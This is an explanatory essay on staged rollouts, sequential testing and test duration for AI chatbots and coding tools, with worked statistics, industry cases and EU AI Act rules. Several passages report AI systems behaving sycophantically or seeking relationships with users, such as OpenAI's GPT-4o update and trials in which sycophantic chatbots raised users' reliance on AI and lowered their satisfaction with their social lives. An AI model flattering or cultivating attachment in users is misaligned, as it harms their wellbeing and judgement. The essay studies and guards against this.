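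An equal split gives the most precise estimate. If a share $q$ of the users in a test get the new version, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to $1/[q(1-q)]$. At 1% the variance is 25 times as large as at 50%, so the confidence interval is five times as wide. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that teams at LinkedIn ignored this difference in precision. Experiments took four steps on average to reach everyone, and teams spent about six days at 5% of traffic and 6.5 days at 50%. Many teams were waiting at 5% for a significant result.

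One week at 10% of traffic is more likely to give a significant result than two weeks at 5%, though most LinkedIn staff in a poll thought the opposite. Many of the second week's visitors have already been counted, so doubling the time adds fewer new users than doubling the share. Xu and colleagues advise teams to leave the early stages as soon as the risk looks small, and to wait for results at the equal split.

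After the equal split, a company may stop briefly at 75% to check that its servers can cope. This check matters if the new model writes longer answers, because each user then needs more computing power. The holdback is optional, and LinkedIn's typically keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month. Xu and colleagues say that teams learn nothing from most holdbacks, so a team should start one only if it has a question to answer. A small company may not have enough traffic to answer it. With 5,500 new users a day, a 60-day holdback of 5% could reliably detect a difference in resolution only if it was at least 1.1 points. A holdback is also hard to justify if the new version is clearly safer.

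### How much harm each stage risks

The expected harm from a stage depends on how many people it exposes and how much worse the new version is:

$$\text{extra people harmed}=N\times s\times(h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $s$ is the share of them on the new version, and $h$ is the harm rate. For example, a service might have ten million users and a harm that affects 0.15% of them under the old version.

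| Harm rate, new version | Extra people harmed at 1% | Extra people harmed at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15% (gross fault) | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.18% (a fifth higher) | 30 | 1,500 |

About 450 users per arm are enough to detect the gross fault. If the company stops the test at that point, the new version harms about nine extra people instead of 2,000, so the test needs an alarm that works while the canary is still running.

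The smaller rise is harder to detect. With 100,000 users on each version, the canary has only about a 41% chance of detecting it. By the earlier calculation, 266,000 users per arm are enough, so the company doesn't need to move half of all users to the new version. That is 2.7% of users on each version, and the expected number of extra people harmed is about 80. An equal split only requires the groups in the test to be the same size, so everyone else can stay on the old version outside the test. A service this large should expose only as many users as its plan requires.

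Testing a change on a small share of traffic can do more harm than testing it on a larger share, because harm accumulates for as long as the test runs. Xu and colleagues describe a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of traffic for two weeks loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full traffic, and still can't detect the drop. Testing it on 50% of traffic for two days can detect the drop and loses only as much as one day at full traffic.

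For the support company, 1% of traffic is 55 customers a day. A fault that affects one customer in 20 would have a 94% chance of appearing on the first day, but one that affects one in 100 would have only a 42% chance. A single case is enough to signal a problem if the fault, such as a reply in the wrong language, never happens under the old prompt. The company might reasonably start at 10% instead and rely on offline tests to catch rarer faults.

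### When a changing split reverses the result

Ronny Kohavi gave the best-known example in a talk for Microsoft (2009). In it, a site with a million visitors a day gives 1% of them a new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The table shows the share of visitors who convert, for example by buying something.

| | Friday (99% / 1%) | Saturday (50% / 50%) | Both days pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 = 2.02% | 5,000 of 500,000 = 1.00% | 25,000 of 1,490,000 = 1.68% |
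| New version | 230 of 10,000 = 2.30% | 6,000 of 500,000 = 1.20% | 6,230 of 510,000 = 1.22% |

The new version has a higher conversion rate than the old one on each day, but a lower rate when the two days are combined. Both rates are lower on Saturday, and 98% of the new version's users came that day, compared with 34% of the old version's. The difference in the combined rates therefore reflects the day more than the version. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

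Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) warns that the error can also make a harmful version look safe. With Kohavi's traffic, suppose an LLM judge flags unsafe responses for 1.5% of the old version's users on the first day and 0.8% on the second. The new version is 0.1 points worse on each day, at 1.6% and 0.9%. When the two days are pooled, the new version's rate is 0.91% and the old version's is 1.27%, so the new version seems to have cut the rate by more than a quarter.

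The remedy is to compare the versions within each period and then average the differences, giving each period the same weight for both versions:

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_d w_d\,(\bar Y_{\text{new},d}-\bar Y_{\text{old},d})$$

The weight $w_d$ is the period's share of all users, which is one half for each day here. The differences are 0.28 points on Friday and 0.20 on Saturday, so the estimated effect is a gain of 0.24 points, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.39. Saturday alone gives 0.20 points and a much narrower interval, from 0.16 to 0.24, because it leaves out Friday's estimate, which is noisy with only 10,000 users on the new version but gets half the weight.

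It is usually simplest to use the early stages only to catch faults, and to measure the effect at the final split over at least a full week. This has a drawback when users keep the version they first got, as they should. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) points out that frequent users tend to arrive early, so the people who join in the final stage visit less often than the average user. If the early stages took in a large share of users, the company should keep the data from those stages and use the weighted average.

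Another solution is to keep the two groups the same size throughout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives a template from Uber in which 1%, 5%, 20% and then 50% of users get the new feature, with a control group of the same size at each stage. The remaining users keep the old version, but the analysis excludes them. Each day then makes up the same share of the data in both groups.

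A company that wants to choose one version and keep it is better off with a fixed split than with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that constantly shifts traffic towards whichever version is doing better. Meta's guide recommends bandits as an advanced way to limit the damage from a weak variant, but they can also increase it. The Google blog describes simulations of a site where frequent users preferred the new version, infrequent users preferred the old one, and frequent users tended to arrive first. The bandit usually picked the wrong version, and it ended with fewer conversions than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 simulations.

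### Why early looks produce false positives

A staged rollout gives the company a reason to look at the data before the test ends. Peeking means checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks significant, without correcting for the repeated checks. This makes false positives more likely. If the new prompt has no effect and the company checks five times at equal intervals, using the 5% threshold each time, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. These probabilities are lower than for independent tests (23% and 40%) because each check includes the data from earlier ones, but they approach 100% as the number of checks grows.

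Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, studied 2,101 commercial experiments whose owners could see the effect's size and significance every day. They estimate that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among experiments stopped this way, the share of discoveries that were false rose from 33% to 40%.

*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, by contrast, found essentially no evidence of p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms, though simulations suggested that it would have detected even a modest amount. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because this one examined the pattern of p-values and the other examined the decision to stop. Firms may also have learned to avoid p-hacking, or may have stronger reasons than academics to want accurate results.

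Even in Berman and colleagues' data, peeking explains only a small part of the false discoveries. A third of the discoveries would have been false without it, because about 75% of the changes had no effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* reaches a similar conclusion from 2,766 experiments, where 18–25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false, mostly because about 70% of the effects were null. Companies therefore still need to repeat important tests even if they stop peeking.

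### Boundaries that allow for early looks

Group-sequential tests let the company check results a planned number of times by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The Pocock boundary uses the same stricter threshold throughout. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very strict and falls almost to the usual threshold by the last look. The table shows both boundaries for the two-prompt test of a one-point rise in resolution, with five looks. Each entry is the number of standard errors the difference must exceed.

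| Look | Users per arm | No correction | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Always valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,900 | 1.96 | 4.56 | 2.41 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 15,800 | 1.96 | 3.23 | 2.41 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 23,700 | 1.96 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 39,500 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 3.04 |
| **False positives over five looks** | | 14% | 5% | 5% | under 5% |
| **Extra users for 80% power** | | | 3% | 23% | up to 94% |

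The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a difference of 3.6 percentage points at the first look, then 1.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 at the next four. If the prompt really adds two points, the test has roughly a two-in-three chance of stopping by the second look. If it adds one point, the company will usually need most of the sample. The four extra looks raise the maximum sample only slightly, from 38,400 to about 39,500 users per arm.

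In a group-sequential plan, experimenters must decide in advance when they will look at the results, or at least how much of the 5% each look may use. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and colleagues define always-valid p-values so that people can watch a dashboard and stop whenever they like, for any reason. If there is no effect, the chance that an always-valid p-value ever falls below 0.05 is at most 5%.

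The usual method compares how well the data fit a range of plausible effects with how well they fit no effect at all:

$$\Lambda_n=\frac{\text{average likelihood of the data over plausible effects}}{\text{likelihood of the data with no effect}}$$

If there is no effect, this ratio is a non-negative martingale with an expected value of 1 at every sample size, so it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check after every user and stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest ratio so far.

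The same calculation gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true effect at once with 95% probability. Zhao and colleagues give the formula that Uber uses:

$$\hat\Delta\pm\sqrt{\frac{V(V+\tau)}{\tau}\left(2\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac{V+\tau}{V}\right)}$$

$V$ is the squared standard error and $\tau$ is the variance of the plausible effects. If effects are typically about one point, $\tau=0.01^2$. With that value and 38,400 users per arm, $V$ is 0.0000125 and the interval extends 1.07 points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary interval. The one-point gain in the first example, which had a p-value of 0.005, would have an interval from about −0.1 to 2.1 points and would no longer be significant. A poor guess at $\tau$ widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid.

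For a launch decision, checking results at a few planned times loses much less statistical power than allowing checks at any time. Continuous checking is worth the lost power when the company needs to catch a fault within minutes.

All these methods also need a correct standard error. Zhao and colleagues checked a week of Uber data every hour, 168 times, and found that the false positive rate was too high if the test treated every session as independent. It fell below 5% once they allowed for repeated sessions by the same user. Delayed outcomes cause another error. The support company waits 72 hours for repeat contacts, so each check should include only customers whose 72 hours are over, because more recent customers may be counted as successes and then contact support again.

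### Monitoring software releases at Netflix

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix monitors new versions of its app. To catch faults early, Netflix's engineers had been repeatedly running tests designed to be run only once. This caused false alarms, and developers searched for bugs that didn't exist.

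The new system compares whole distributions because an average can hide a fault. For example, it measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. If the longest delays get longer and the shortest get shorter, the average can stay the same while people with slow connections, who are the most likely to leave, wait longer. An AI company should compare the whole distribution of its reply times in the same way.

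In one canary test, the system detected longer delays after 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the system detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. According to Lindon and colleagues, the old tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer. The system used a 1% threshold in both cases. When it detected the longer delays, it could only estimate that the median delay had increased by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, which is enough to stop a release but not to describe the fault.

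The method needs a lot of data. For a group of 10,000 observations, the paper's formulas give a 95% band around the whole distribution that is about twice as wide as the band for a single look. Narrowing it to the single-look width takes about 4.2 times as many observations. Netflix can collect that many quickly because people press play constantly. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments (2022)* shows on data from a streaming canary that adjusting for other information can shorten the wait for a result.

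A test that stops only when it finds a fault might never end if there isn't one. Lindon and colleagues therefore also stop the test once the data exclude any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has chosen. This tolerance works like a non-inferiority margin, and it means the developer doesn't have to pick an arbitrary time to end a canary release that shows no fault.

An AI company can copy this system for crashes, error messages and delays, which the software records at once. Unsafe advice takes longer to detect because an LLM judge needs time to read the conversation, its flags are often wrong, and the harm may affect one user in a thousand.

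### Stopping early for harm but not for benefit

The support company's plan allows stopping early for harm but not for success. Many release systems work the same way. Netflix's delay test detects only increases, and Kohavi, at Microsoft, advised aborting if the new version was significantly worse on an important metric.

The main argument is that waiting does more harm when the new prompt is dangerous than when it is good. If the company launches a good prompt two weeks later, customers get slightly worse support for those two weeks, but if it stops a dangerous one two weeks later, people may get hurt. Stopping early for success also cuts short the measurement of the guardrails, which often need as many users as the primary metric. It exaggerates the benefit too, because a test that stops at the first O'Brien-Fleming look must have measured a gain of at least 3.6 points, even if the true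 gain is two.

Stopping early for harm can't create a false success, so the company doesn't have to make the success test stricter to compensate. But false alarms will stop some good versions. With five uncorrected looks, a harmless prompt has about a 7% chance of setting off the alarm on any one guardrail, and up to a 21% chance of setting off at least one of three. Using a Pocock boundary on each guardrail to correct for the repeated looks keeps the total to at most 7.5%. As argued earlier, alarms don't need correcting for the number of guardrails, since each covers a different harm. They do need correcting for repeated looks at the same guardrail, because otherwise an hourly check would eventually stop almost every version.

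Unequal stopping rules are hardest to justify when the new version is safer. If it halves the number of dangerous answers, running the test to the end needlessly leaves half the users with the more dangerous version. To protect both groups, the company should stop the test if either version breaches a safety floor and give everyone the version that passes.

A test should stop early only for injuries, unsafe answers or broken software, and the company can judge everything else at the planned end. Kohavi warns that a new design can do worse at first simply because people aren't used to it. A rule that stops the test after an early drop in ratings or time spent would favour whatever users already know, and might end the test of a less flattering chatbot within a week.

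Stopping a test early doesn't change its error rates if the remaining messages can't change the result. Under the support company's plan, a prompt fails if it gives five unsafe answers among the first 1,000 gas messages, so the test can stop at the fifth. In the earlier example, where 2.2% of answers were unsafe, the fifth would come after about 227 messages on average. Stopping there would spare customers about 17 of the 22 unsafe answers expected in 1,000 messages.

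### Automatic rollback

Uber's system can turn the feature off, keep the current share of traffic, or move to the next stage. When it detects a significant fall in a metric, it alerts the developers, and either they or the system can turn the feature off. Li, Mao and Bojinov's algorithm also sets the percentage of traffic at each stage, balancing the risk of harm against the speed of the rollout.

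An automatic stop is clearly right for crashes and error messages, because the signal is reliable and delay is harmful. For flags from an LLM judge, a sensible compromise is to automatically stop adding users and have people read the flagged conversations the same day. If the possible harm is severe, the company should turn the version off before anyone reads the conversations.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, so the complaints that exposed its fault came too late to limit the fault to a small group of users. A company should hold each stage for longer than its slowest safety measure takes to produce a result. For the support company, that means at least three days if it counts repeat contacts as a warning sign.

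Meta recommends using a feature flag, a setting that controls which version each user gets, so that a company can switch a variant off without releasing new software. With a chatbot, however, the old prompt then continues conversations that the new one has shaped, and any bad advice stays in the history. A product with memory may also have stored things that the faulty version encouraged people to say. The company therefore needs a list of everyone the version reached, so that it can correct the advice or clear the memory. It should also practise switching the variant off before the test begins.

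### Who goes first

Volunteers are the obvious first users because they know the version is experimental and are more likely to report faults. But they tend to be enthusiasts, and few people in a crisis join a beta programme, so finding no problems among volunteers is weak evidence that the version is safe for the most vulnerable users. A company can still run a valid A/B test by randomly assigning volunteers to the old and new versions, as long as it applies the result only to volunteers.

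It is less clear whether paying customers should come before or after everyone else. They have bought a service and may depend on it for work, which is a reason to spare them the roughest versions. But always trying new versions on free users puts the risk on people who can't afford to pay. Drawing the early group at random from all adult users spreads the risk more fairly and gives a more representative result. The draw should also cover every region and language because, as Zhao and colleagues note, a feature tested in a couple of cities can still fail elsewhere.

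The company also needs to draw a new set of users for each test. If it reuses the same hash calculation, the same 1% of people will get every new version first. With a new draw each time and 50 canaries a year, about 40% of users will be in at least one, and very few will be in more than three.

Minors should not be in the first group, because they can't consent in the way an adult can. But if they are left out of the test altogether, they will first use the new version at full release, with nobody watching for problems. A better order is to finish the adult canary, pass the offline tests for minors, and then run a separate staged rollout for them. If minors are 5% of ten million users, 1% of them is 5,000 people. That is enough to catch a gross fault, but detecting a doubling of the 0.15% harm rate takes 15,700 minors per arm, or about 3% of all minors in each.

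### Consent

People rarely know that they are in an A/B test. In March 2026, someone published a complaint about tests in Claude Code and later withdrew details of it, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic was testing. But it is fair to ask what users should know.

Companies have a convincing argument for testing a change of tone without asking users, since they change their products all the time without asking and a test exposes fewer people than a launch. But the argument assumes that launching the new version to everyone would be acceptable, which isn't true when the company is running the test because it doesn't know whether the version is safe.

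Secrecy also makes problems harder to trace. Someone who relies on a coding tool and finds it has got worse can't tell whether the cause is their own work, the tool or an experiment. Anthropic's three changes in March and April affected different groups of users on different schedules, and at first the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Showing the version number in every session and including it in every fault report would help both users and the company without revealing what is being tested.

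A reasonable policy would base consent requirements on risk, though this is a suggestion and not an industry standard. For ordinary changes, a clear general notice and a way to opt out are enough. A test needs explicit consent if the new version might foreseeably affect someone's health, money, education or job. Consent does not justify testing a version that fails a safety floor. People should be able to opt out before the company assigns them to a version. If they can opt out only afterwards, those who dislike the new version will leave, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

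### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these tests. It exempts testing done before a company puts a system on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, under the provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 60 sets the terms on which companies may test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a test environment supervised by an authority. According to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original article applied to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. These include some systems used in education, employment and access to essential services.

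The conditions in the 2024 text are much stricter than those of ordinary A/B testing. The company needs an approved test plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of participants, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and after a serious incident it must immediately fix the problem or suspend the test.

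The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those defined by their purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. It also describes a new Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in more types of product, such as machinery.

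Articles 60 and 61, on real-world testing and consent, are in a different chapter, so the delay doesn't postpone them directly. But it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is uncertain how much the two articles can require of anyone before December 2027.

Most A/B tests of chatbots will probably fall outside these articles. A support chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, and Article 60 mainly covers systems that aren't yet on the market, while a new prompt changes a system that's already on the market. An AI tutor that assesses students is more likely to count as high-risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk systems on the market before the new deadline must meet the full requirements only if the company substantially modifies them afterwards. A company that tests a substantially different model in such a tutor in 2028 would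 need legal advice before any student sees it, even if the canary includes only 1% of students.

The EU's general rules on personal data apply whatever the level of risk, and the amended AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, leaves them in place. A company therefore needs a lawful basis for having an LLM judge or a human reviewer read customers' conversations during a test, even when the AI Act imposes no obligations on the company.

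## How long a test must run for each kind of change

Once a rollout reaches the split at which the company measures the effect, the company has to decide how long to stay there. The minimum duration is the longest of three times:

$$T_{\min}=\max(T_{\text{sample}},\;T_{\text{week}},\;T_{\text{outcome}})$$

A test's length depends on how long it takes to reach the planned number of users, to cover whole weekly cycles, and for the outcome to appear. In the support company's original plan, these take 14, 7 and 3 days, so the sample size determines the length. The test of prompts A and B needs 39.5 days of traffic, rounded up to 42 to cover whole weeks. The plan adds three days at the end because the outcome time starts when each user first gets their version.

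### Why one large day isn't enough

A service with ten million daily users could recruit the 76,800 people in the original plan within an hour. The confidence interval would be as narrow as the support company's after two weeks, but the result would describe only the people who were online in that hour.

Use of AI products varies by day of the week. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used Syntea, an AI study assistant, most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. Suppose a new tutor prompt raises the share of correct answers by 2 points on weekdays and lowers it by 3 points at weekends, with equal use every day. The true effect over a week is about 0.6 points. A test run only on a Tuesday measures 2 points, however many students take part. A ten-day test measures 1 point if it starts on a Monday and zero if it starts on a Saturday, because it counts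 three days of the week twice.

A short test also includes too large a share of frequent users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a site with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. On any one day, about 150 people visit, and two-thirds of them are daily visitors. If the second group visited on only one day in ten, daily visitors would make up 91% of a one-day test, 66% of a one-week test and 56% of a two-week test. Recruiting more people on the same day does not change these shares.

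Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, doubling the length of a test only halves this bias. Their correction recalculates the effect with each day left out in turn and uses the differences to estimate the bias. In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.33, it reduced the bias from 0.022 to almost zero. When the effect also faded as users got used to the change, the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013.

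### Novelty and learning effects

A novelty effect is a response that fades as users get used to a change. A learning effect, which some authors call primacy, is a response that grows as users learn how to use the change. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on msn.com that replaced an Outlook.com button with a Mail app button. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the button's gain shrank rapidly from day to day. People probably kept clicking because they expected their usual mail page, then learned that the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the test to avoid annoying users.

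The simplest check is to plot the difference between the two groups against the number of days since each user's first exposure. In the control group, day one is the day a user would first have received the new version. A falling curve suggests novelty, and a rising one suggests learning. If the curve is still rising or falling when the test is due to end, Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend running the test longer.

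The plot can mislead if the mix of users changes along the curve. Suppose a new prompt helps daily users by 4 points and occasional users not at all, and these effects stay constant. If the groups are the same size, the curve starts at 2 points. By the fifth day of use, nearly everyone left is a daily user, so the curve has risen to almost 4 points without any user learning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found a similar pattern in Bing Copilot conversations, where apparent trends came from differences between people who started at different times, not from changes in individual users.

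The company should follow a fixed set of people, such as everyone who joined in the first week, and compare whole weeks. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), a LinkedIn paper, reports that results from tests launched at a weekend can look very much like novelty effects. LinkedIn's system checks for novelty effects automatically, and most of the experimenters it alerted hadn't expected any.

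A test can separate user learning from seasonal changes by giving one group the new prompt later than another. The company assigns users at random to three groups. One keeps the old prompt, one gets the new prompt immediately, and one switches to it in week three. That week, the second and third groups use the same prompt and differ only in their experience with it. If the experienced group solves 63% of problems and the newcomers solve 61%, the two-point difference comes from learning. This design needs many users and has to be set up before the test. Sadeghi and colleagues instead use an ordinary two-group test and subtract the early gap between the groups from the late one. Their method has more statistical power, but a seasonal change in the effect can look like learning.

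### Carry-over through memory

Carry-over is harder to see because both the product and the user can retain information from earlier chats. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of memory by randomly choosing which participants' chatbots could read their earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but after four weeks it had made little difference to most outcomes.

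Earlier conversations can still affect users when the software has no memory of them. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot even though the researchers reset the chat history after every conversation.

To separate the two, a company can randomise memory as well as the prompt, which makes four groups. If the prompt's effect grows over time only where memory is on, the stored information is probably responsible. The company can also give everyone the same prompt at the end of the test. Any difference that remains between the original groups is carry-over.

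### When more days add little precision

Running a test longer narrows the confidence interval only if the extra days add information. The support company's primary metric counts each customer's first problem, so a second month would help only if new customers entered the test.

For measures that repeat every day, Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, derive how much narrower the interval gets when the same users stay in the test for $T$ days:

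$$\frac{\text{width after }T\text{ days}}{\text{width after 1 day}}\approx\sqrt{\frac1T+\rho\,\frac{T-1}{T}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's results on different days. In 500 YouTube experiments, running for 14 days instead of one narrowed the confidence interval for crashes by 58%, but the interval for daily active users by only 24%. With new users every day, both intervals would have narrowed by about 73%. People who visit YouTube every day this week will probably do so next week, so each further day adds little information about them.

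The figure for daily active users implies that $\rho$ is about 0.55, so the interval can never be more than about 26% narrower than on the first day, however long the test runs. Xu and colleagues likewise found that for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, extra time added much less precision after the first week. Doubling the number of users narrows the interval by 29% immediately. Data from before the test can help even more, because they show how active each person already was. Under Li and Yu's model, two weeks of earlier data would narrow a seven-day interval for this metric by about 60%.

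A company that has enough users after a week should continue the test only to measure slower outcomes or to see whether the effect changes. It can't use Li and Yu's formula to decide whether to continue, because the formula assumes that the effect stays constant.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that it later reversed or repaired. The dates below come from Anthropic's postmortem, but the tests in the last column are inferred from its description of each fault.

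| Change | Live | A test that would probably have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Two weeks, on a random sample of users, with a separate result for those who do difficult work |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | One week, on people who return to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A broad offline evaluation, then one week on ordinary coding users |

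Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, some users of Claude Opus 4.6 waited so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. Anthropic's internal tests found that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most people stayed on medium. After five weeks, Anthropic restored the higher default.

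The internal tests had found the tradeoff between speed and quality, but they couldn't show whether users would accept it. A very short live test might have given the wrong answer, because people notice faster replies at once, but a poor edit may not cause trouble until days later. The test should therefore have measured how much of the code was still in place after a week. Results for difficult work matter because an average over mostly simple tasks could hide the loss in quality. The company should use people's work from before the test to identify which users do difficult tasks, since the setting might change which tasks they attempt.

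The second fault appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. By then, the temporary copy of the conversation that saves the servers from reprocessing it has expired, and they must process everything again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a conversation with 900,000 tokens (pieces of text), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic meant to reduce this reprocessing by removing old reasoning once. Instead, the change removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every later request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning for the current step. Each request also missed the temporary copy, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits drained faster.

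A canary that ended after 50 minutes would have missed the bug, even with a million sessions. The test had to include people who came back after lunch or the next morning and then continued for several turns. It wouldn't have needed many, since about 100 idle sessions per arm were enough in the earlier invented example. A scripted test that moved the clock forward would have been quicker. Code review could also have worked. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the relevant code, though Opus 4.6 did not.

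More time would probably not have exposed the problem with the length limit, which had already passed weeks of internal testing. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the drop was three percentage points from a success rate of 60%, a live test would need about 4,300 users per arm to detect it, or about 11,900 if it was 3% of that rate. Claude Code could presumably reach either number within a week. The test would also have to keep the model fixed, because the limit launched on the same day as Opus 4.7.

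InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun editing code straight away instead of studying it first. This shift may have been an early warning, but Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, and a comparison over time can't isolate the effect of one change. In a randomised test, tracking this behaviour could reveal a fault before broken code does.

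Anthropic has promised broader evaluations as well as the soak periods mentioned earlier, in which a change stays with a limited group before it is released more widely. The postmortem doesn't specify how long a soak period will last. The length matters less than what users do during it, since even several weeks wouldn't have caught the idle-session fault if no one in the group had left a session idle.

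### How long effects on people take

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Randomised trials of three or four weeks give some idea of how slowly these interactions change.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab mentioned earlier. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

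Among people with equal daily use, voice chatbot users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text chatbot users on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on a scale from 1 to 5. These small advantages disappeared among people who used the chatbot longest. Discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence.

The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness might have been seasonal. Voice made people talk for longer, up to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment. The main analysis compares scores at the end of the trial, which doesn't show when the differences arose.

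Kirk and colleagues give better evidence on timing. In their trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal calculations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship, to varying degrees. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. If the advantage shrank steadily, a one-week test would have measured it at about 10 points.

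Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, instead grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks with these versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same question a month later, and the researchers found no significant effect. Neither emotional nor social health improved. A company that tested these versions for only a few days would measure most of their appeal but miss most of the attachment.

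Some effects appear sooner. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, with a conversation every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family, a shift that appeared early and lasted. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. In a separate experiment with short conversations, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic chatbot over the other two, so it would have won a quick preference test.

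Other trials have found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chatbot conversations with three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Three weeks is too short to rule out slower effects, and none of these trials shows what happens after several months.

### What companies do

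Published tests of AI products vary widely in length.

| Product | Length of test | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, a mental-health chatbot | About 48 hours per cycle | Return the next day |
| GitHub Copilot's code suggestions | 5 to 14 days, mostly at least 7 | Speed, acceptance, repeated use |
| A coding model for Google's engineers | 7 working days | Accepted and surviving code |
| QuintoAndar's property search | 32 days | Clicks and scheduled visits |

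The Copilot team chose its test durations to reflect sustained use and reduce day-of-week effects, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. A five-day test can't do either very well. For the Google model, *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a power analysis showing that seven working days gave a large enough sample for most key metrics. But seven working days include two weekdays twice, so those weekdays count more in the results.

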